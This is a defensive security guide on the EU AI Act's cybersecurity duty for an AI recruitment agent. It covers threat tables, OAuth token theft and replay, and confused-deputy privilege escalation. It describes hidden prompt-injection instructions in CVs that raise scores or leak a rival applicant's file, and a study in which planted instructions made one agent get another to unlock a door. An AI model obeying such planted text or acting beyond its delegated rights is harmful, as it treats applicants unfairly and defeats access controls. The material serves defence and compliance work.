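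The boundary is also less clear than the scope suggests. The draft defines an "operational vulnerability" as a weakness in the environment, configuration or use of an AI system, and its definition of configuration includes "integration settings that influence model behaviour". A provider could argue that the file reader's permissions are such a setting, which would bring an over-powerful tool within the draft's scope. If the table covers both halves, it needs the row either way, and only the reference in that row would change.

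### Placing the hard cases

The draft defines direct and indirect prompt injection, but Article 15 doesn't name prompt injection at all. The closest item on the Act's list is manipulated inputs, labelled "adversarial examples or model evasion".

Model evasion is the better of these two labels because it covers any attack that alters correct behaviour on specific inputs. The draft describes an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation, such as artificial noise in an image, and a hidden paragraph of instructions hardly fits that description.

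The draft covers measures against threats to generative models in a separate clause, 10.6. DIN's contents list shows that this clause takes up less than a page and has no subheadings, while each of the five listed attack types has a subheading for every verb. A provider may therefore have to work out much of its response to prompt injection without detailed guidance from the standard, even though prompt injection is the most obvious AI-specific threat to an agent that reads strangers' documents.

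For data poisoning, the Act's list refers to the "training data set", and the draft's scope repeats the phrase. But the draft's definition of a data poisoning attack also includes data that a system uses while running or retrieves from a store. An agent's provider needs this broader definition, since the company in the example trains no model but keeps 50,000 applications. A standard can't extend the list in the law, so the row for the retrieval store should cite the general duty of Article 15(5) as its legal basis and the draft's clause 10.1 as a source of measures.

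Read literally, the wider definition also covers a CV that the agent is scoring, because the CV is data in use. Hidden instructions in it would then count as both data poisoning and prompt injection. To avoid duplicates, a team can sort these threats by how long the text stays in the system. A CV that misleads the agent during one task belongs under prompt injection, and a CV or note that can resurface in later tasks belongs under data poisoning. The routine month-end job turns prompt injection into data poisoning, and the table should have a row for each.

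Some threats combine an AI-specific weakness with a conventional one. For example, an applicant might get the agent to quote a rival's file in an email. This can happen because the model follows a stranger's instructions and because the agent can open every applicant's file while dealing with only one applicant. The two weaknesses should have separate rows because they call for different measures and often different people. Narrower access rights would protect the rival's file even if the model obeyed the instruction.

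### The columns, with one row filled in

The following row covers the most common kind of attempt, in which an applicant hides instructions to get a better score. The measures are examples and not a complete defence.

| Column | What belongs in it | Entry for the recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | What the attack would damage | The candidates' scores, and with them fair treatment of the other applicants |
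| Entry point | Where the attacker's text, code or credential comes in | A CV, through the applicant tracking system |
| Threat | Who does what, and to what effect | An applicant hides instructions that make the model raise the score |
| Legal basis | Words of the Act first, clause of the draft second | Article 15(5), manipulated inputs; prEN 18282, clause 10.6 |
| Prevent | Measures that stop the attack | The host program compares the text in the file with the text visible on the page and removes the difference |
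| Detect | Measures that reveal an attack or an attempt | The host program logs every removal and flags CVs with text addressed to a model |
| Respond | First action after an alert | Hold the application back from the scheduling agent and send it to a recruiter |
| Resolve | Removal of the cause and repair of the damage | Keep the CV out of the store, delete notes based on it and score the affected candidates again |
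| Control | Limits on the damage if the attack succeeds | A recruiter reads every shortlisted CV and a sample of the rejected ones |
| Test | How the team checks the measures, and how often | Before each release, score pairs of CVs that differ only in planted instructions and count how often the score rises |
| Residual risk | What remains, and who accepted it | Instructions in visible text may pass the filter; the company's head of product accepts this until the next release |
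| Owner | One named person for each measure | The company's security lead; for the manual checks, the employer's head of recruitment |

The threat entry should be a full sentence. "Prompt injection" alone would not show whether the team has to protect a score, a mailbox or a database, and it would be unclear what counts as failing the test.

The owner column matters because the provider does not control every measure. In this row, the employer has to read the CVs. The software company must put that into the instructions for use, or it is relying on a measure that nobody has agreed to carry out.

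### Ranking the risks

Traficom's matrix rates a system on a four-level scale, from low to very high, for three factors: its importance to core business, its autonomy and complexity, and the sensitivity of its data. The recruitment agent works with a second agent and handles confidential information, so it would rate at least high on the last two. The matrix helps an organisation decide whether to build an agent at all, but it can't rank the rows of the table because it rates the system as a whole. It also measures importance to the business, while the Act concerns health, safety and fundamental rights.

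Many teams rank individual threats by scoring likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two. The result looks precise but can mislead because the scores are ordinal, which means they show the order of the levels but not the distance between them. Severity 4 is worse than severity 2, but not necessarily twice as bad.

Applicants hide instructions for the recruitment agent in their CVs once or twice a month, and when one succeeds, another applicant loses an interview. A team might give this threat 5 for likelihood and 2 for severity, which multiply to a score of 10. Theft and replay of the mailbox token is rare but serious, so it might get 2 for likelihood and 5 for severity, which also makes 10.

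The team can replace the scores with estimates of how many people each threat affects. The numbers here are invented but plausible. If one in ten of about 18 attempts a year succeeds, around two applicants a year lose an interview. If the token theft has a 5% chance of happening in a given year and would expose the correspondence of 20,000 people, it exposes an average of 1,000 people a year. Losing a fair chance at a job is worse than having a stranger read an email, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But the equal scores hid a difference that the team ought to discuss.

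The ranking can also depend on how the team numbers its levels. A threat with likelihood 1 and severity 5 scores 5, and a threat with likelihood 2 and severity 3 scores 6. If the team numbers the same five levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, the products become 16 and 8, and the order reverses.

Writing estimates in ordinary units, such as "once or twice a month" or "up to 20,000 people", is safer, with a range where the team is unsure. The team then looks first at threats that could seriously harm many people, unless it can show that they are very unlikely. It can compare the others in pairs and record its reasons. It should also mark rows that share a cause. One CV can start the entire attack described earlier, so a measure near the start of that attack lowers several risks at once, and they all rise if the measure fails.

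### Checking the table against threat catalogues

A team that relies on its own imagination will miss some threats. Published catalogues help to find them, but they differ in the kinds of entries they list.

The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which the software security foundation OWASP published in December 2025, is the threat list that fits AI agents most closely. According to Traficom's summary, it includes goal hijacking through prompt injection, misuse of tools, abuse of identity and privileges, poisoned memory and insecure communication between agents. It covers both AI-specific and conventional threats, which makes it a useful supplement to prEN 18282.

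It would also add a row to the recruitment agent's table. The item on human trust covers attackers who exploit people's excessive faith in an agent's recommendations. For example, a recruiter might accept a high score because the agent justifies it fluently, which weakens the manual check in the control column above.

The ten items overlap, so they work better as a checklist than as rows in the table. A "rogue agent" may result from prompt injection, which the list already covers under goal hijacking. "Cascading failures" can begin with a model's own error, and a failure that involves no attacker falls under the robustness duty in Article 15(4).

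MITRE ATLAS is a continually updated knowledge base of tactics and techniques used against AI systems. Tactics are an attacker's aims at each stage, and techniques are ways to achieve them. This arrangement suits attacks that unfold in several steps, because a team can follow the path from the CV to the mailbox and check that the table has a measure at each stage. That is hard to do with a flat list of ten risks.

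ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on security threats to AI systems, is useful mainly for its vocabulary. CEN-CENELEC adapted the definitions of data poisoning and model theft in prEN 18282 from a draft of it. The two standards are therefore likely to have similar gaps, which makes ISO/IEC 27090 a weak independent check on a table that already follows prEN 18282.

ETSI EN 304 223, from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems over their lifecycle. It lists measures rather than attacks, so a team would compare it with the table's columns for measures. The European Commission told CEN and CENELEC to take ETSI's work into account where appropriate, but following EN 304 223 does not itself create a presumption of compliance with Article 15.

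For the conventional rows, Traficom points to older methods such as STRIDE, a Microsoft scheme that sorts threats into six types, including spoofing and elevation of privilege. Traficom considers STRIDE insufficient on its own for AI. For the recruitment agent, it would be reasonable to combine OWASP's agentic list for broad coverage, ATLAS for multi-step attacks and STRIDE for threats to tokens and servers.

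### Grading how well a measure is proven

Measures listed in the table can deserve very different degrees of trust. Neither the Act nor the draft's list of clauses includes a scale for rating that trust, but three grades are enough for most purposes.

- An established measure has a published standard and wide use, and its effect follows from its design. When a token expires, a mail service that checks expiry dates rejects it, whoever holds it.
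- A partial measure has a measured benefit and known failures. A filter for hidden text in CVs belongs here, because it can miss cases and flag innocent ones.
- An experimental measure has only research evidence behind it, such as good results in its inventors' own tests.

The grades also bear on what the law expects. The Act refers to the generally acknowledged state of the art, which the European Commission's request explains as capability based on consolidated findings and accepted as good practice. The request adds that this does not necessarily include research "still in an experimental stage". The explanation is addressed to the standards bodies, but it suggests that a provider need not adopt every promising defence from a recent paper. Leaving out an established measure would be much harder to defend. Similarly, the draft allows a provider to use an alternative where a technique is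 not reasonably attainable, if the provider justifies the choice in its technical documentation.

A grade applies to a measure against a particular threat. Token expiry is established as a way to limit how long a thief can use a token, but it doesn't stop a thief who acts before the token expires, and it doesn't protect against a manipulated score. A grade also doesn't show how much a measure achieves. A partial measure that stops most attacks may be more useful than an established one that closes a minor gap. But the provider knows that a partial measure will sometimes fail, so a row that depends on one for prevention needs a stronger measure under "control".

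## Stolen and replayed access tokens

prEN 18282 leaves out token replay because it is a conventional threat, but the defences against it are better specified than those against most other threats in the table. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) sets out the baseline. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, published it after public review as the consensus of its community, so it is good evidence of the generally acknowledged state of the art. The baseline will change, and a draft, *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2025), already proposes additions for threats discovered since.

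### Why a stolen token works

A bearer token works for anyone who holds it because the mail service checks only that the token is genuine, has not expired and covers the request. If someone steals a copy, the agent can keep using its own without detecting the theft.

A strong login does not help either, because the recruiter entered any password or phone code only once, when approving the agent's access. Rapid7's *Safeguarding Salesforce* (2025) notes that attackers with stolen OAuth tokens can gain lasting access without stealing a password or getting past multi-factor authentication.

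### Where agents leak tokens

Access tokens have long leaked through logs. Lodderstedt and colleagues consider an attacker who can read only a service's log files and finds usable tokens there. An agent adds a second set of logs, because its developers record tool calls to find out why it did something. If they record the complete request, these logs also contain the token.

The recruitment agent's plain configuration file is another obvious place for an attacker to look for tokens. Backups include copies of such files, and developers copy them when sharing a working set-up with a colleague.

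Third-party integrations are harder to see. When a company connects an outside product to its mailbox, the vendor holds the token, often alongside those of all its other customers. A single break-in at the vendor can expose hundreds of companies.

An agent can also send a token to a counterfeit service. Lodderstedt and colleagues describe one that collects tokens from clients and replays them at the real service. The attack works when someone configures the service's address after the software is built, which is how companies usually connect agents to MCP servers.

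The last kind of leak is specific to agents. A token can enter the model's context when a developer writes it into the standing instructions, a tool returns an error message that quotes the failed request, or the file reader opens the wrong file. The host program then resends the token to the model in every round, and the model may copy it into an email, a memory note or a message to another agent.

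### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft, a sales software company. Businesses connect it to other services, including Salesforce, where many keep their customer records. In August 2025 attackers used stolen Drift tokens to enter connected Salesforce accounts. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's advisory, the campaign ran from 8 August to at least 18 August, and the attackers systematically exported large volumes of data.

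The attackers had both access and refresh tokens, according to The Hacker News (2025), and Google told the outlet it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025) lists support cases, accounts, users and sales opportunities among the exported records. The attackers were looking through these records for more credentials, such as Amazon cloud keys and tokens for the data platform Snowflake. Wiz reports that they also got into a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes on 9 August through Drift's email integration.

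Salesloft revoked all connections between Drift and Salesforce on 20 August, by Field Effect's account. That was twelve days after the first known misuse.

Short-lived access tokens alone would not have stopped this, because the attackers could use the refresh tokens to get new ones. Sender-constrained tokens would have stopped replay from the attackers' own computers, provided that Salesloft stored the keys separately from the tokens. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, lists a simpler barrier, which is for a service to accept a token only from registered devices or network addresses. Narrower permissions could have reduced the loss, though they would not have prevented the theft. A sales chat agent presumably needs to look up single accounts, not export every support case.

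### Context.ai and Vercel, 2026

Context.ai made an AI office product that users could connect to their Google accounts. One user worked at Vercel, which hosts websites and applications. Securonix (2026) traces the incident to February 2026, when a Context.ai employee downloaded cheating scripts for the game Roblox and infected a computer with Lumma Stealer, a program that steals credentials.

According to VPNCentral's *Vercel confirms breach after Context.ai compromise exposed some customer secrets*, Context.ai acknowledged that someone had compromised the OAuth tokens of some users, and that one of these tokens was then used to access Vercel's Google Workspace. Vercel's 19 April bulletin, as summarised in Auxiliar AI's *Vercel security incident*, reports that the attacker took over an employee's Workspace account and then moved on to Vercel's internal systems. Trend Micro reports that this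 exposed environment variables for a limited subset of customer projects. Environment variables are settings that a program reads when it starts, and they often include passwords and keys. By 24 April Vercel had found a few more affected accounts and signs of a separate compromise, which Apostol (2026), in *Vercel Investigation Discovers More Compromised Accounts in Context.ai Breach*, describes as apparently unrelated.

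The missing measure in this case was probably token revocation. According to Securonix's timeline, Context.ai found and blocked an intruder in its cloud environment in March but had not yet noticed that tokens had been stolen. If it had revoked every user's token then as a precaution, the attacker could not have used one to enter Vercel's workspace, unless they had already done so.

As far as the published accounts show, neither attack involved manipulating a model. Both reached companies that had simply connected an AI product to an ordinary business account, as the employer in the recruitment example does when a recruiter approves access to the mailbox.

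### Keep tokens outside the model's context

The host program can attach the access token when it sends a request to the service, so the model never needs to receive it. A hidden instruction then can't make the model reveal the token.

However, the model must not be able to get around this. The recruitment agent's file reader can open the configuration file that holds the tokens, so the software company should move them into a secrets store, a program that releases credentials only to approved processes. The file reader should run under an account that can open only the folder of CVs. The host program should also remove credentials from error messages and logs before they reach the model.

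This measure is established because the OAuth standard already requires confidential storage of refresh tokens, ordinary software commonly uses secrets stores, and the effect follows from the design. A filter that redacts tokens from text is only a supplement, since it catches only the token formats it is configured to detect.

### Short lifetimes

Galluzzo and Regenscheid recommend that access tokens last no more than an hour, and less where the risk is higher. They concede that a single limit is hard to justify for every system and allow longer lifetimes where other safeguards exist, such as revocation or proof of possession. Their draft addresses US federal agencies and their cloud providers, and the comment period ended on 30 January 2026. It has no legal force in the EU, but providers can compare their own token lifetimes with its recommended limit. According to KPMG, guidance tailored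 to AI agents is still to come. NIST's February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), is an early step.

A token's lifetime limits how much a thief can copy with it. Suppose a thief steals the token for the store of 50,000 applications and copies two records a second. Copying the whole store would take just under seven hours. If the theft is equally likely at any moment in the token's lifetime, the thief has half of that lifetime left on average.

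| Token lifetime | Average time left | Records copied on average | Records copied at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 days | Practically all 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 3,600 (7.2%) | 7,200 (14.4%) |
| 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 600 (1.2%) | 1,200 (2.4%) |

The thief with the 30-day token gets the complete store in about 99% of cases, because the token would expire too soon only if it had less than seven hours left. On average it would have 15 days left, enough to copy the store 52 times.

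These figures depend on how fast the thief copies records. At 167 records a second, a thief can copy every record in five minutes, so a ten-minute token lifetime must be combined with a rate limit on the store. A thief with the mailbox token can send a fraudulent job offer within seconds, whatever the token's lifetime.

But a thief with permanent access to the configuration file that leaked the token can take each new one as it arrives, and would need about 42 ten-minute tokens to copy the store.

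Short-lived tokens are an established measure and add only modest load. Replacing a token every ten minutes takes 144 requests a day to the authorization server. But if that server goes down, the agent stops working within ten minutes, and the provider should consider this risk under the robustness duty in Article 15(4).

### Narrow scopes and a single audience

A scope is the set of permissions attached to a token. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend limiting it to the minimum the software needs, down to particular actions on particular resources, and having the service check every request against it. The token for the store is already read-only, which prevents a thief from planting invented applications but not from copying real ones. A narrower scope would allow searches that return, say, ten results each, but no bulk export. Narrow scopes are an established way to limit damage, but a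 thief can still replay the token within the permissions that remain.

Audience restriction limits where a token works, while scope limits what it can do there. *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0*, by Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, defines the mechanism. When the host program requests a token, it puts the address of the service it wants to use in a "resource" parameter. The authorization server writes the intended recipient into the token, and any other service must refuse it.

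Each token request should name only one service. If the scheduling agent had a single token for both the calendar and the HR database, anyone who broke into the calendar service could use that token to read staff records. The token could also grant more permissions than the agent needs. If it were requested with "read" and "write" for both services, the agent could read from and write to each, even if it only had to write to the calendar and read from the database. Where several customers share a service, the service address in the request should also identify the customer.

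The restriction also protects against the counterfeit service. If an impostor tricks the agent into connecting, the host program requests a token for the impostor's address, and the real mail service rejects that token. This works only if the parameter contains the address the agent actually sends its requests to.

Experts disagree on how practical audience restriction is. Galluzzo and Regenscheid want every token to name its audience and every service to reject tokens that don't, preferably with an immediate alert. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023) write in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* that audience restriction has proved too cumbersome for many deployments, and they consider sender-constrained tokens more robust. Their objection carries little weight for the recruitment agent, which already uses a separate token for each service. Audience restriction is an established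 mitigation for replay at other services, but it doesn't stop an outsider from using a stolen mailbox token at the mail service itself.

(An MCP server that calls another service should likewise obtain a token of its own and not pass on the agent's, a matter of delegated authority as much as theft.)

### Sender-constrained tokens: DPoP

A sender-constrained token works only with proof of a cryptographic key held by the client it was issued to. A thief with the token alone can't use it. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend such tokens and name two methods in practical use. The newer one, DPoP, is short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession. For the mailbox, it would work like this:

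1. **Key pair.** The host program generates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may see. The private key produces signatures, and the public key can only check them.
2. **First proof.** When the host program requests an access token, it attaches a short signed message. This proof contains the public key, the method and address of the request, the time and a random identifier.
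3. **Binding.** The authorization server checks the proof and ties the new token to the public key, for example by writing the key's hash into the token. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data.
4. **A new proof for each request.** Every time the host program contacts the mail service, it signs another proof, which now also includes a hash of the access token.
5. **Server check.** The mail service verifies the signature, the method, the address and the time. It then checks that the hash matches the token and that the proof's public key is the one to which the token is bound. If any check fails, it refuses the request.
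6. **Replay cache.** The mail service remembers each proof's identifier for as long as it would accept that proof, and refuses a second request with the same identifier.

Fett and colleagues prefer an acceptance window of seconds or minutes. They say the replay cache may not be feasible when several servers share an address but not memory. A captured proof could then work again within the window. The proof also covers only a request's method and address, not its content, so someone who captured both the proof and the token might be able to send a different email. DPoP relies on HTTPS encryption to prevent such a capture.

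Another weakness is that a client chooses the time in its own proofs, so someone who briefly controls the agent could sign proofs dated next week and take them away. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who prepares proofs at work to use later on another machine. The remedy is a nonce, an unpredictable value that the service issues and each proof must include. Without nonces, access tokens should be short-lived, because a proof that contains a token's hash is useless once that token expires.

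### Mutual TLS, and when to choose which

TLS is the encryption protocol behind HTTPS. Normally only the server presents a certificate, a document that links a public key to its holder. In mutual TLS the client presents one too, and proves while connecting that it has the matching private key. *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens* (Campbell, Bradley et al.) describes how an authorization server uses a hash of the client's certificate to tie a token to it. The service checks the hash against the certificate on the current connection and refuses the request if they don't match.

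This needs no separate proof for each request and no replay cache, and the encrypted connection also protects the content of the request. But the service must know in advance to ask for a certificate, because the connection is set up before the token arrives. Many companies also end the encrypted connection at a proxy, an intermediate server that forwards requests. The proxy then has to pass on the certificate details, and Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that it must remove forged details sent from outside.

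| | DPoP | Mutual TLS |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of the key | A signed message with each request | The certificate on the connection |
| Content of the request | Not covered by the proof | Protected by the connection |
| Main demand on the service | Check proofs and remember identifiers | Request certificates; configure proxies correctly |
| Best suited to | Programs on users' devices or in browsers; services behind proxies the provider doesn't control | Connections between servers whose operators can agree on certificates |

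Mutual TLS is the better first choice for an agent that runs on a server and connects to a few fixed services, if the provider can arrange the certificates at both ends. Self-signed certificates can also work, so the company may not need to run a certificate authority. DPoP is the better choice when the agent runs on recruiters' laptops, or when an outside service supports DPoP but not client certificates.

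Both methods are established against replay from another machine, but only where the service actually performs the check.

### Where key-bound tokens fail

An attacker who controls the machine that holds the key can usually defeat either method. The file converter in the recruitment example runs with the agent's access to the server. If the private key is in a file next to the tokens, the converter can copy both, and the binding won't stop an attacker from using the stolen tokens.

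Keeping the key in a hardware security module, a device that signs with a key but never releases it, would prevent the converter from stealing the key. The converter could still request signatures while it runs on the server. In the attack described earlier, the stolen mailbox token kept working after the employer had switched the agent off. With the key in hardware, and nonces to rule out proofs prepared in advance, switching off the server would also end the misuse.

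Binding an access token to its client does not help when the agent itself makes the harmful request. If instructions in a CV cause the model to email a rival applicant's file, the host program still attaches a valid token and signs a valid proof.

Services that accept only bearer tokens are a more common obstacle. According to Fett and colleagues, a service unaware of DPoP would most likely accept a DPoP-bound token as an ordinary bearer token. A thief could then replay the agent's tokens even though they appear protected. Services that support both kinds must reject a bound token that arrives without a proof. The company can test this by sending its own bound token without a proof. An authorization server may also answer a DPoP request with an ordinary bearer token, which the host program should discard if the protection matters.

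For such services, the company can only use short token lifetimes, narrow scopes and, where the service offers it, a list of permitted network addresses. The list stops replay from elsewhere on the internet but not from another program on the same server.

### Refresh tokens

A short-lived access token gives little protection if a long-lived refresh token is kept beside it. The thief who needed 42 ten-minute tokens to copy the store could use the refresh token to request them. Lodderstedt and colleagues call refresh tokens an attractive target because they represent the full access granted to a client.

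How to protect a refresh token depends on the client. A confidential client has its own credentials at the authorization server and must present them whenever it uses a refresh token, so a stolen refresh token is useless by itself. For this reason, DPoP does not bind such refresh tokens to its key. The client's credentials become the secret to protect, and if they are a password stored in the same configuration file as the refresh token, a thief who copies the file gets both. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend that clients authenticate with a private key instead, which the company can keep in hardware.

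A public client, such as a program on a recruiter's laptop, can't keep its own credentials secret. The baseline requires the authorization server either to bind the client's refresh token to a key or to rotate it. With rotation, each refresh token works once, and the server returns a new one with every access token. If a thief and the agent both try to use the same refresh token, the server detects the second attempt as reuse. It can't determine which of them is the thief, so it revokes the active refresh token, and the recruiter has to approve access again.

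Rotation detects theft sooner when access tokens are short-lived. If an agent refreshes every ten minutes, a theft is exposed within about ten minutes of the thief first using the stolen refresh token, as long as the agent keeps refreshing. If the agent is idle from Friday evening to Monday morning, the thief can go undetected all weekend. The host program should therefore refresh on a schedule, even when there are no CVs to read, and treat an unexpected refusal as a possible theft. Two copies of the agent must not share a refresh token, because the second to refresh would trigger a false alarm.

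Rotating refresh tokens is an established way to detect replay, but it only partly prevents it, since the thief may use the token first. Galluzzo and Regenscheid call for additional controls on refresh tokens that software uses without a person present, including device registration, detection of suspicious use and, where possible, revocation and proof of possession. The authorization server should also let unused refresh tokens expire, so that a forgotten integration loses its access. For tokens issued in the agent's own name, the simplest solution may be to have no refresh token and let the host program authenticate with its private key each time it needs a new access token.

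### Revocation

Revocation cancels a token before it expires. It is an established mitigation for refresh tokens, because the authorization server that issued them also checks them. It is only a partial mitigation for access tokens, because many services verify a token's signature themselves without contacting the authorization server, so they may accept a token that the server has revoked. Galluzzo and Regenscheid acknowledge that immediate revocation everywhere is not always possible in such systems. They point to two IETF drafts that would speed up revocation, one of which describes a status list that services can consult.

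Short access token lifetimes close most of this gap. If access tokens last ten minutes, a thief loses access at most ten minutes after the server revokes the refresh token. With a 30-day access token, the thief could keep access for up to a month. For the most sensitive data, a service can instead check every token it receives with the authorization server, which adds a request each time.

To revoke stolen tokens, the software company also needs a list, prepared before launch, of every token the agent and its integrations hold, with the service, the permissions and the person who can cancel it. The list should contain identifiers, never the tokens themselves. The order of steps after a theft is part of incident response, but Context.ai's experience suggests one rule for the table. The company should treat a break-in on a system that stores tokens as a theft of all of them until it can prove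 otherwise from the logs.

### Settings for the recruitment agent

In the example, the company might give each of the five tokens a single audience and move them all from configuration files to a secrets store.

| Token | Lifetime | Permissions | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant tracking system | 10 minutes | Read new CVs, write scores | Mutual TLS |
| Store of 50,000 applications | 10 minutes | Search only, with a speed limit | Mutual TLS |
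| Recruitment mailbox | 1 hour at most | This mailbox only | DPoP if the mail service enforces it; otherwise a list of permitted addresses |
| Calendar | 1 hour at most | Create and change interviews | As for the mailbox |
| HR database | A single use, if supported; otherwise 10 minutes | Read interviewers' names and departments | Mutual TLS |

The mailbox is likely to remain the weakest row, because neither the software company nor the employer decides which tokens the mail service accepts. If the service accepts only bearer tokens, the residual risk column should record that a thief who gets the token and can send requests from a permitted address can read and send the recruiter's mail for up to an hour. If the thief also gets the means of renewing the token, this access lasts until somebody notices.

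## The confused deputy and excessive privileges

Short-lived and sender-constrained tokens make it hard for an outsider to use the agent's access, but they don't help when the agent itself uses that access on behalf of someone who should not have it.

### Hardy's compiler

Hardy describes the classic case in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). It happened in the late 1970s at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers ran a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file, so Tymshare gave it permission to write anywhere in the compiler's directory, which also held the billing file. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing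 records.

The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, and could not specify which it was using for a given file. UT Austin's lecture notes *Confused Deputy* attribute the problem to too much "ambient authority", meaning permissions that apply automatically to whatever a program does.

The obvious repairs failed because a check for the billing file's name would have missed other sensitive files, and a ban on writing to the directory would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to do so. Hardy stresses that the code was correct when written and became wrong only when Tymshare widened the compiler's permissions. The same can happen to a working agent when an employer gives it another tool.

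### Capabilities and their limits

Hardy's solution is the capability, a reference that identifies a resource and grants access to it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output. Customers could pass on only capabilities they had, so nobody could make the compiler write to the billing file just by knowing its name. Most operating systems have something similar called a file descriptor, which is a handle to an open file.

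In the recruitment agent, the host program could give the model a reference to one applicant's file instead of a tool that opens any of 50,000 files by number. Limiting access this way is a good design principle, but only a partial mitigation for agents.

One reason is that the services around the agent already work with accounts and permission lists. Hardy warns that systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes got the disadvantages of both. Another reason is that a program with two capabilities can still use the wrong one. Fixed code determines which output goes to which file in a compiler, whereas an agent's model chooses at every step, and a stranger's text can influence the choice.

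References also leak more easily when they are text. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server may return a handle, such as a workflow number, that the model then includes in later tool calls. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as authentication, because an attacker might obtain or guess it. The server should check that the handle belongs to the user named in a verified token.

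### Consent given to one client and used by another

The confused deputy problem can arise in the protocol itself, even when no model is involved. An MCP proxy server connects many MCP clients to an outside service, such as a calendar company, which treats the proxy as a single app with a fixed identifier. When a recruiter approves that app, the calendar company stores a cookie in the recruiter's browser so that it doesn't have to ask for approval again.

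An attacker can then register their own client with the proxy and send the recruiter a link. If the recruiter clicks it, the calendar company finds the cookie from when the recruiter approved the proxy for a different client, and skips its consent screen. The proxy sends the resulting authorization code to the attacker's client, which exchanges it for a token.

To prevent this, the proxy must ask for consent itself. It must keep a list of the clients each user has approved and check that list before contacting the calendar company. Its consent page must name the client, the permissions and the address that will receive the code, and that address must exactly match the registered one. The proxy must not set the cookie that records approval until the user approves, or an attacker could bypass the page.

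The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), discourages the open form of client registration that this attack uses, but keeps it for compatibility. In the preferred method, a client identifies itself by a web address where it publishes its details. A proxy should still ask for consent under this method, because the calendar company's cookie would work in the same way. Consent for each client is an established measure against silent reuse of an earlier approval, but only a partial one against impersonation, because a published document can't prove which program on the user's computer will receive the code. An attacker's program could therefore appear on the consent page under a trusted name.

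### Tokens passed on to another service

A second protocol fault occurs when an MCP server accepts a token meant for another service and forwards it. The receiving service may treat the token as already checked, and its log may record the wrong source for the request. Someone with a stolen token could extract data through such a server.

The Model Context Protocol requires servers to reject any token not issued for them. A server that needs to call the calendar must get a separate token from the calendar's authorization server. This is an established measure because it relies on the audience check described earlier. The software company can easily test it by sending the server a valid token for a different service and confirming that the server refuses it.

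None of this helps if the server has no authorization. The Model Context Protocol makes authorization optional, and servers that communicate directly with the host program on the same machine take credentials from their environment instead. The US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) found that many implementations omit authentication, and that those with it often don't distinguish between permission to read, change and delete. It also criticised the lack of a way to exchange role-based permissions when a connection starts.

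That report predates the July 2026 revision, but the changes the Agentic AI Foundation describes mostly concern the sign-in process. For example, a client must now check which authorization server sent a response, if the response identifies the server. Such checks don't determine which applications a recruiter may read, so support for MCP is not evidence of access control.

### A model with more rights than the person asking

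In the second form of the problem, OAuth works as intended. Suppose the recruitment agent's account can read all 50,000 applications, and any recruiter can ask the agent questions. A recruiter who handles sales jobs asks about candidates for the legal department, whose files the recruiter isn't allowed to read. The agent reads the files and answers. The store allows this because it checks only the agent's account, which has permission.

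The NSA describes a real example from GitHub, where developers keep code in public and private repositories. Users of GitHub's MCP server granted blanket access, so a malicious or compromised tool could read a private repository and publish its contents in a public one.

The person behind the request may also be an outsider. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) combined a web search agent with an agent that controls a smart lock. The search agent had no tool for opening doors, but hidden instructions in its configuration made it ask the lock agent to open the front door, and the lock agent obeyed. The attack also worked when the instructions came from retrieved content.

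Ji and colleagues classify all such cases as privilege escalation, which they define as any action outside the smallest set of tool calls and messages that fulfils the user's request. This definition is broader than the usual one, because an agent that opens an irrelevant CV has escalated its privileges even if its account has always had access to that CV.

The definition usefully states what least privilege aims for, but Ji and colleagues acknowledge that T is often unknown in advance. A company can only approximate it with permissions. Nannini and colleagues recommend starting with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people.

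### Why a system prompt is not an access control

A sentence in the agent's system prompt (its standing instructions), such as "Show recruiters only the applications they may see," does not enforce access limits. As Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) explain in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, the sentence makes a forbidden tool call less likely, but no mechanism stops the call if the model produces one anyway.

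A low failure rate gives little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If the instruction fails in 1% of hostile attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If the store itself rejects the request, the attacker can't change that by writing more persuasive text.

The same objection applies to some checks in the agent's own code. Kaptein and colleagues point out that an agent able to write and run code could, in principle, write code that bypasses these checks. The check should therefore run at the service or in a separate gateway that the agent can't alter. A system prompt is still worth having because it prevents some mistakes, but it is at best a partial measure, and the table should not list it as access control.

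### Effective rights in the recruitment example

To authorise an action properly, the store must identify the person asking, the agent acting and the record requested. A token with the scope "read applications" provides only part of this information. The Model Context Protocol's security guidance lists relying on a token's scopes without server-side authorisation logic as a common mistake.

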